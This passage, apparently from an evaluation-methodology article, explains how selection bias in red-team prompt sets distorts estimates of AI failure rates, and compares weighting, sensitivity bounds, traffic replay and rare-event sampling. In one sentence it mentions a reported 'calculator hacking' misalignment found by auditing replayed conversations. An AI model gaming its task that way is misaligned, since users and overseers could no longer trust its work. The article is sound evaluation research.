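Meng's identity assumes that the sample is part of the population. In it, $\delta$ is defined only for messages in traffic, so the identity cannot cover a prompt that a red-teamer invented. As with the weights, the analyst can work with kinds of prompt instead. Let $s(x) = f_E(x)/f_T(x)$ measure how over-represented kind $x$ is in the test, and suppose the model fails at the same rate, $m(x)$, on test and traffic prompts of that kind. If every kind in the test also occurs in traffic, the error of the expected raw rate is $\mathrm{Cov}\{s(x), m(x)\}$, taken over traffic. In the four-kind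 example, the correlation between $s$ and $m$ is 0.997, while the message-level correlation in Meng's identity is 0.06 for the same 13-point error.

### A known bias in PRISM

In their PRISM experiment, Kawano and colleagues applied the identity to real ratings. They treated 68,371 rated replies as the whole traffic of one service and divided them into 63 groups, one for each pairing of 21 language models with three conversation types. At each turn, participants had picked one reply to continue with, and they rated the chosen replies 81.7 out of 100 on average and the rejected ones 54.1.

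The researchers then drew 100 samples at each of several sizes, using a rule that included chosen replies at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones. The published averages imply that the sample mean was about 3.7 points too low. At the 5% sample size, the correlation of 0.029 gives an error of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Because the rule would favor rejected replies just as strongly, drawing 20% instead of 5% would leave the bias unchanged but roughly double the correlation.

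The intervals got worse because they narrowed around the wrong value. With random samples, the typical error for one group was 2.5 points when the researchers drew 10% of the replies and 1.7 points when they drew 20%. A bias of 3.7 points is about one and a half times the typical error at 10% and more than twice the typical error at 20%. Meng calculates that a nominal 95% interval contains the truth more than half the time when the bias is under two standard errors, but almost never when it exceeds five.

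Prediction-powered inference, which uses the human ratings in the sample to correct an automatic judge, did not fix the problem. The judge, GPT-5-nano, scored chosen replies only about 5 points above rejected ones, while participants rated the chosen replies about 28 points higher. The judge's errors therefore differed by about 23 points between the two groups, and because the sample was biased, this difference biased the correction too. By this arithmetic, the method would remove less than a fifth of the bias.

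PRISM is a mild case in one respect, because selection depended only on whether the participant had chosen the reply. The dataset records that choice, so an analyst could remove the bias by weighting on it. The experiment measures the bias that remains when the analyst doesn't know to do this.

### An unknown preference for failures

A more practical way to bound the error is to ask how strongly the selection favoured failures. Let $G$ be the chance that a failing message on a given topic enters the test, divided by the chance for a successful one on the same topic. By Bayes' rule,

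$$\text{odds of failure in the test} = G \times \text{odds of failure in traffic}.$$

Ignorable selection means $G = 1$. For any other value, the analyst divides the test odds by $G$ within each topic, converts them back to a rate, and weights the topics as usual. The table shows the results for the chatbot when phrasing is unrecorded.

| $G$ | Failure rate, sensitive messages | Failure rate, ordinary messages | Estimated failures per 100,000 messages |
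|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 1.0% | 1,307 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.10% | 137 |
| 33 | 0.58% | 0.031% | 42 |
| 100 | 0.19% | 0.010% | 14 |
| Truth | 1.5% | 0.012% | 41 |

As the analyst raises $G$ from 1 to 100, her estimate falls from 1,307 to 14 failures per 100,000 messages. This range contains the true value but is too wide for most decisions. Setting $G$ to 33 comes close to the true total only by luck, because the real factors are about 13 for sensitive messages and 85 for ordinary ones.

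The topic-weighted estimate, at the top of the range, is still an upper bound on the true rate if red-teamers favour failures at all ($G > 1$) and prompts behave the same in the test as in use. This bound has its own random error, because the test yields only about two failures among its 200 ordinary prompts. The resulting 95% interval for the failure rate on ordinary prompts runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

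Recording phrasing as well as topic would move the top of the range to 41 per 100,000. It would not narrow the range for a given spread of $G$, because values of $G$ up to 100 would take the estimate below 1 per 100,000. It would change which values of $G$ are believable, though. Once prompts match on phrasing, the remaining preference for failures comes from things like the writer's skill, and red-teamers who raised the failure rate on sensitive adversarial prompts from 20% to 40% would have a $G$ of only 2.7. A $G$ between 1 and 3 gives 15 to 41 per 100,000, which a developer could use. But the limit of 3 is a judgement about red-teamers, and the graded prompts provide no evidence for it.

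### Two published alternatives

Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, developed a similar method for medical studies, now called the marginal sensitivity model. In terms of prompts, it compares the odds of selection given the features and the outcome with the odds given the features alone, and assumes that they differ by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

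$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\text{odds of selection given } x \text{ and } y}{\text{odds of selection given } x} \le \Lambda .$$

A computer then adjusts each case's weight within these limits, while keeping the weighted features matched to the population, and finds the lowest and highest possible averages.

When failures are rare, the low end is almost the same as with $G$. For $\Lambda = 100$, the chatbot's topic-weighted range starts at 13 per 100,000. But Tan's limits are symmetrical, so they also allow for red-teamers who avoided failures, which puts the high end at about 99%. Since red-teamers look for failures, an analyst who uses Tan's model on a red-team set should drop the upper half.

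Tan also suggests reporting the smallest $\Lambda$ at which a conclusion would change. In an invented example, 70.0% of drinkers and 58.3% of non-drinkers get headaches after adjustment for income. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the rate if everyone drank could be as low as 64.5% and the rate if nobody did as high as 66.9%, so the apparent effect of alcohol could disappear. The smallest such $\Lambda$ is about 1.4. With this approach, the analyst doesn't have to name a plausible limit in advance, but the reader still has to judge whether 1.4 is large. Tan concedes that this judgment can be "enormously difficult", because the meaning of $\Lambda$ depends on which features the analyst has already adjusted for.

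The Andridge–Little approach uses the recorded features to estimate how much error selection on unrecorded features could cause. Andridge and colleagues set out the version for proportions in *Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples* (2019). The analyst combines the features into a proxy, the best available predictor of the outcome, and assumes that each outcome is determined by a hidden, normally distributed score, with failure when the score is above zero. A parameter $\phi$ sets how selection depends on the proxy and the hidden score. Selection depends only on the proxy when $\phi = 0$, which makes it ignorable, and only on the hidden score when $\phi = 1$.

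The data show how far the proxy's average differs between the sample and everyone else, measured in standard deviations. The model multiplies that gap by

$$k(\phi) = \frac{\phi + (1-\phi)c}{\phi c + (1-\phi)}$$

to get the gap in the hidden score, where $c$ is the correlation between proxy and score in the sample. The multiplier is $c$ at $\phi = 0$, 1 at $\phi = 0.5$ and $1/c$ at $\phi = 1$. A proxy with $c = 0.9$ keeps it between 0.9 and 1.11, while one with $c = 0.2$ lets it run from 0.2 to 5. The range of estimates is thus narrow when the recorded features predict failure well, which is an attractive property that $G$ and $\Lambda$ lack.

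The approach has done reasonably well in surveys. In *A simulation study of diagnostics for bias in non-probability samples*, Boonstra, Little and colleagues (2019) found that a related index predicted the true bias better than other diagnostics, even when they assumed the wrong degree of non-ignorable selection. Hammon and Zinn tested the index for proportions on an artificial volunteer sample drawn from a German social survey and on a real online sample about political attitudes. They report good performance overall, provided the data meet several conditions.

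Red-team sets look like a poor fit for the index. Suppose topic is the only recorded feature, and a developer matches the test to traffic on topic, so that 2% of the prompts are sensitive. The proxy then shows no gap, and the index shows no bias for any $\phi$, even if every prompt in the test is adversarial. With the original mix, topic varies much less in traffic, where 98% of messages are ordinary, than in the test, where 80% are sensitive. Unless $c$ is above 0.94, the model's formula then gives the hidden score a negative variance at $\phi = 1$, so there is no upper limit to report. A smoother proxy built from many features might behave better, but nobody appears to have tried this on prompts.

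### When a ranking survives

Developers often care less about a new model's failure rate than about whether it is better than the old model. Selection bias partly cancels in such comparisons because both models can answer the same prompts. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the old model fails on message $i$, −1 if only the new one does, and 0 if both fail or neither does. Meng's identity also holds for $d$, so the error in the comparison depends on the correlation between selection and $d$.

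Only prompts that one model fails and the other passes affect the ranking. The new model ranks higher if "old-only" failures (prompts that only the old model fails) outnumber "new-only" ones. If the test contains three times as many old-only failures as new-only ones, the new model is also better in traffic unless the selection process was at least three times as likely to pick up an old-only failure as a new-only one. Tan recommends this kind of tipping point, and the analyst can calculate it from the grades. If the prompts are weighted, she compares weighted totals instead of counts.

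In the chatbot example, the test can rank two versions in the wrong order. Suppose a new version fixes half of the failures on sensitive adversarial messages but triples the failure rate on ordinary plain ones, from 0.01% to 0.03%, and still fails on every ordinary plain message that the old version failed on. The test failure rate drops from 13.1% to 6.7%. In traffic, the new version removes 1,000 failures and adds about 1,958, so the rate rises from 41 to 51 per 100,000. The test was more than 6,000 times as likely to include a failure that the new version fixed as one it introduced, and a factor of two was enough to reverse the ranking. In Meng's terms, a correlation of 0.00006 between selection and $d$ would cancel the true difference.

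Weighting by topic and phrasing would restore the right order on average over many tests, but usually not in a single test, because the 100 ordinary plain prompts have only a 2% chance of containing any of the new failures.

If the new model fails no more often than the old one on every kind of prompt, and the comparison within each kind also holds in traffic, no selection of kinds can reverse the models' order. A developer can compare the models kind by kind, although kinds with few prompts will leave some comparisons unsettled. The order is also safe if the selection was unrelated to which of the two models fails. That is plausible when red-teamers wrote their prompts without access to either model, but it isn't guaranteed. In the chatbot example, the two versions had different weak spots, and the red-teamers tested only one of those weak spots.

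It is least plausible when staff kept prompts because one of the two models had failed on them. In the earlier batch of 1,000 similar prompts, the model failed 5.9% of the time overall but 42.5% of the time on the prompts that staff had kept after one failure. A second model with the same overall failure rate, but whose failures were unrelated to the first model's, would fail on only about 5.9% of the kept prompts. It would look seven times better even though the two are equally good. A similar effect may be part of why OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did poorly at predicting whether real failure rates would rise or fall.

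The same sensitivity methods can bound the difference between two AI models. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* applies the Andridge–Little model separately to the two arms of a medical trial, and needs only average features for the people who did not take part. The arms need separate statistical models because each patient gets only one treatment. An analyst comparing two AI models can run both on every prompt and bound the difference directly. This avoids combining the worst case for one model with the best case for the other when no single pattern of selection could produce both.

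Ranking closely matched models takes a large sample even without selection bias. Kawano and colleagues cite Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2026), who studied shrinking benchmarks to small, carefully chosen subsets. They found that ranking two models of similar accuracy consistently took so many questions that a random subset did about as well as a chosen one.

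## Which data would give a trustworthy rate?

If a developer can replay a random sample of traffic with a new model and grade the replies, as in deployment simulation, it does not need red-team prompts to estimate a failure rate. This method measures failures on users' own messages, so the developer does not have to assume that test prompts and traffic prompts of the same kind fail equally often.

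Replay needs large samples when failures are rare. To estimate the chatbot's rate of 41 failures per 100,000 messages to within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence, the developer would have to grade about 230,000 random messages. Automatic graders make that practical. Even so, OpenAI says its replay experiments can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### When weighting is still worth doing

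Weighting is most clearly useful to evaluators who can't see the traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share real conversations with academics or independent researchers, because those conversations are private. But weighting requires only the share of traffic that each kind of conversation makes up, and a company could publish those shares as a table without releasing any conversations.

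The table has to cover combinations of features. Suppose the chatbot's developer announced that 2% of messages are sensitive and 0.2% are adversarial, without saying how often a message is both. An analyst who treated the two as unrelated would expect about 400 sensitive adversarial messages a month, when there are actually 10,000. Even with the right failure rate for every kind of prompt, she would estimate about 24 failures per 100,000 instead of the correct 41.

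Weighting can also help when nobody can replay an agent's conversation because its files or tools have changed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with stand-ins for tools that store or change data. The stand-ins return invented responses in the right format. These tests caught failed tool calls but did not cover the real back-end systems, stored data or side effects. A developer could instead build a few hundred tasks with working tools and weight each kind of task by its share of traffic. This again assumes that the agent fails equally often on built and real tasks of the same kind.

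The cost of grading is a weaker reason to use red-team prompts instead of traffic. If an expert needs an hour to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, it takes that hour whether the prompt came from a red-teamer or a user. Red-team prompts produce more failures per hour of grading, but a developer can get much of the same advantage from traffic by sampling risky messages more often, at a rate it sets itself.

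### Sampling risky messages at a known rate

Take the earlier example of a filter that flags 100,000 of 10 million messages, where the model fails on 5% of flagged messages and 0.02% of the others. Staff drew 5,000 messages from each group to describe traffic. Now suppose they also replay and grade those messages. A flagged message had one chance in 20 of selection, so it stands for 20 messages, and an unflagged one stands for 1,980. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard formula from survey sampling, adds up the failures using these weights:

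$$\hat\mu_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in R} d_i\,y_i .$$

On average the sample contains 250 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, so the expected estimate is

$$\frac{250(20) + 1(1{,}980)}{10{,}000{,}000} = 69.8 \text{ per } 100{,}000,$$

which is the true rate. The developer set the selection chances, so it doesn't have to estimate them. Within each group, the lottery was no likelier to pick a failure than a success.

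Splitting 10,000 grades evenly between flagged and unflagged messages gives a standard error of about 20 per 100,000, compared with 26 for 10,000 messages drawn uniformly. Nearly all of the even split's error comes from the unflagged group, where staff expect to find only one failure. In more than a third of samples they find none, and the estimate drops to about 50 per 100,000. The best split, about 1,350 flagged messages and 8,650 unflagged ones, reduces the standard error to 16. Heavy oversampling of flagged messages would help more with a better filter. If the filter missed a tenth as many failures, the even split would be as precise as more than 100,000 uniformly drawn messages.

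Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Pinterest never uses the score as a label, and the weights undo its effect on selection. If the safety models change, the interval around the estimate may widen, but the estimate should not shift. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the scores as with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%.

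Random sampling does nothing about a bad grader. In many policy areas, Dobi and colleagues find that labelling problems and changes in topic cause more day-to-day movement than sampling error does. They give a standard correction. If the grader catches a share $r$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $v$ of acceptable cases, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - v}{r - v}.$$

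When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the corrected figure a lot. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies would flag 163 replies per 100,000 when the true failure rate is 70 per 100,000. The formula recovers 70 if the analyst knows both error rates exactly, but it gives 125 if she assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and 14 if she assumes 0.15%. Pinterest leaves its main figure uncorrected and monitors the labeller's error rates instead. For rare failures, it would be safer to have people check every reply the grader marks as a failure, plus a random sample of those it passes.

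### Grading a random part of the sample

When people can grade only some of the reference sample, prediction-powered inference can cover the rest with corrected automatic predictions. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, show how to do this when some cases are likelier than others to get a human grade. Let $\hat y_i$ be the prediction, $H$ the part of the sample that people grade, and $\xi_i$ the chance that they grade message $i$ once it is in the sample. For a weighted reference sample, the estimate is

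$$\hat\mu_{PPI} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in R} d_i\,\hat y_i + \sum_{i\in H}\frac{d_i}{\xi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\right].$$

The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total prediction error. If people grade a random sample of messages, each selected with a known probability, the result is right on average however bad the predictions are. In Datta and Polson's simulations, estimated probabilities worked about as well as known ones, but only because whether a message was graded depended on recorded features and the model used to estimate the probabilities was correct.

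The predictions can come from a red-team set. When the analyst weighted the chatbot set by topic alone, she estimated 1,307 failures per 100,000. She could use the same topic rates, 16.1% for sensitive messages and 1.0% for ordinary ones, as predictions for traffic and have people grade a random sample of it. The correction would average about −1,266 and bring the estimate back to 41. But the predictions are so poor that the corrected estimate would have nearly twice the variance of a plain average of the sample's grades, so she would do better to ignore the red-team scores.

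Kawano and colleagues saw the same effect on a public benchmark, where weak predictions raised the typical error from 0.082 to about 0.106. Multiplying the predictions by a fitted slope kept the error at about 0.08. In the chatbot example, the best slope is about 0.1, and the red-team scores then reduce the variance by only 1%.

Even the exact failure rates for the four kinds of prompt, used as predictions, would reduce the variance by only about 10%, because four in five sensitive adversarial messages still succeed and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The same rates are much more useful for deciding which messages to grade. If the developer sampled each kind in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes, it would need only about a third as many grades as with uniform sampling. Rough failure rates from red-teaming can therefore reduce the number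 of grades a traffic sample needs. If those rates are wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

Developers usually want a separate rate for each topic or product, which leaves few grades for each. Kawano and colleagues therefore pull imprecise group estimates towards values predicted from similar groups. With 10% of PRISM's replies graded, this lowered the typical error for a group from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

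Guerdan and colleagues address the harder case where nobody has graded any of the target traffic. Their doubly robust estimator adds an AI judge's ratings to the outcome model, which predicts human ratings. The intervals are valid only if the error of the weights multiplied by the error of the outcome model shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the target sample, so either the weights or the outcome model can be mediocre if the other is good.

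One test based on PRISM used ratings of controversy-guided conversations to estimate the average rating of unguided ones, with GPT-5's ratings standing in for people's. Averaged over many simulated conditions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average 93% of the time, and 86% of the time on a second dataset about harmful content. On PRISM, plain inverse weighting missed by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, while the unweighted average missed by only 1.3. Part of the reason may be that the version of inverse weighting tested divides by the number of ratings instead of the total weight, so any error in the overall level of the weights carries through to the estimate.

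| Method | Grades from traffic | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting a red-team set | None | Test and traffic prompts with the same features fail equally often; overlap; a correct model for the weights |
| Guerdan and colleagues' estimator | None | Test and traffic prompts with the same features fail equally often; overlap; at least one good model |
| Prediction-powered inference, estimated grading chances | Some, chosen by an unknown rule | The choice depends only on recorded features; a correct model for the chances |
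| Prediction-powered inference or Horvitz–Thompson, known chances | A random part | Every message had a chance of selection |

All four also need accurate grades and outcome stability. The first three depend on assumptions about how people chose what to grade, and labelled data cannot test those assumptions.

### Failures too rare for random samples

Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution, called the proposal, that produces more failures than the original distribution. It weights each case by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. This weight is the same density ratio as before, but here researchers can calculate both probabilities because they design the proposal. A red-team set is like an importance sample with an unrecorded proposal, so its weights can't be calculated directly.

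Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to inputs. They defined formal distributions, such as random sequences of English words, and estimated how often small language models would produce a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling requires known input probabilities, and nobody can write these down for every message a user might send. It is also likely to return zero if its search finds no failing input.

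Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's replies to it would be harmful. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight the replies to correct for the difference from the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the altered copy has to produce every kind of failure that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that otherwise a few replies can get enormous weights and the estimate may collapse, which is another form of the overlap problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation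 in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in failure.

How much these methods help estimate the failure rate in real traffic depends on why the failure is rare. Suppose a model fails once in a million messages. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, studying the replies to 1,000 random prompts closely enough would reveal the rate. But if one prompt in a million always fails, 1,000 random prompts have a 99.9% chance of including no such prompt, and sampling more replies to them won't help. Real failures probably lie between these two cases. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to defeat any safeguards. They found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of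 magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a sample. They estimate each prompt's probability $p$ of eliciting the failure, convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line predicts the worst prompt in a much larger collection. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

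This method suits failures so serious that a developer mainly needs to know whether even one will occur. It requires the test prompts and deployment prompts to come from the same distribution, so an analyst who applied it to a red-team set would forecast the worst result of further red-teaming.

### Counting what red-teamers find

Developers can use red-team findings to decide which failures to count in real traffic. Suppose red-teamers discover that a customer-service model invents a refund policy when a customer sounds desperate. Staff can write a grading rule for invented policies and apply it to a random sample of traffic. The rule should cover any invented policy, however the customer sounds, because ordinary users may trigger the same failure in other ways. If an accurate grader finds no cases in 200,000 random replies, the rate is below about 1.5 per 100,000 with 95% confidence.

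Staff can also find new failures in the traffic. OpenAI reports that automated auditing of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release, and that this was the only new kind of misalignment it identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. A developer should then count the new failure in a fresh sample, because rare failures become categories only if they happen to appear in the first sample, and those that do will, on average, look more common there than they are.

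### What a traffic sample leaves out

A probability sample represents only the messages that had a chance of selection. OpenAI's samples, for example, left out several products and users who had not allowed it to use their data. Suppose the chatbot's sample covers 70% of messages and shows 41 failures per 100,000. If the other 30% fail three times as often, the overall rate is about 66 per 100,000. Sampling more of the covered messages would make the estimate of 41 more precise, but it would still exclude the other 30%.

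The difference could well be large, because people may choose temporary chats or opt out of data use when their subject is sensitive. For products such as coding agents, where users do quite different things, a developer should report a separate rate or none at all.

What people ask also changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of English WildChat prompts using MAUVE, a measure of text similarity that is near 1 when two collections match.

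| Groups of prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Users who joined at different times or sent different volumes | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

In a small selection of prompts, later ones tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit formatting instructions. High-volume users often sent the same template repeatedly, so a few of them may account for some of the gap between places. A low score doesn't prove that failure rates differ, because prompts can change in ways that don't affect whether the model fails.

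A model with a new ability, such as working alone for hours, will receive requests that nobody sent to its predecessor, so archived traffic can't include them. OpenAI also lists new tools, world events and seasons as causes of change in traffic, and suggests replaying the most recent traffic available. Jones and colleagues add that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The remaining remedy is to release the new model to a small share of users and grade a sample of the resulting traffic. These users should be chosen at random because people who volunteer for a beta test may differ from other users.

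### What to record about each prompt

Red-team sets will still be the only evidence of some failures, and they are much more useful if the analyst knows how each prompt came to be included. Pinterest stores every sampled item with its weight, and every label with the versions of the instructions, policy and model that produced it. An evaluation team could keep a similar record for prompts.

| Record | What to write down | What it allows |
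|---|---|---|
| Author | A code for the person or model that wrote the prompt, and whether it came from ordinary use | Standard errors that allow for clusters of related prompts |
| Instructions | Exact wording, assigned topic and tactic, any reward for failures | Separating the author's choices from the organiser's |
| Retries | Every attempt and rewording, the number of runs, and which models the author could try | Separating lucky failures from reliable ones |
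| Curation | Who kept or discarded the prompt, by what rule, and on which model's results | Calculating the chance that the prompt stayed in the set |

The share of prompts that cause a failure depends heavily on how many times each prompt is tried. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without any jailbreak. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful reply. A note that a prompt "caused a failure" could therefore mean that the model's most likely reply was harmful, or that at least one of 10,000 sampled replies was.

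To estimate a failure rate, an analyst needs to know about the prompts staff discarded as well as those they kept. Suppose a model fails on 59 of 1,000 prompts, and staff keep all 59 failures and a random tenth of the successes, about 94. The failure rate in the kept set is 39%. If staff recorded the rule, the analyst can count each kept success ten times and recover the original 5.9%. If they kept only the failures and no count of the rest, no weighting can recover the rate.
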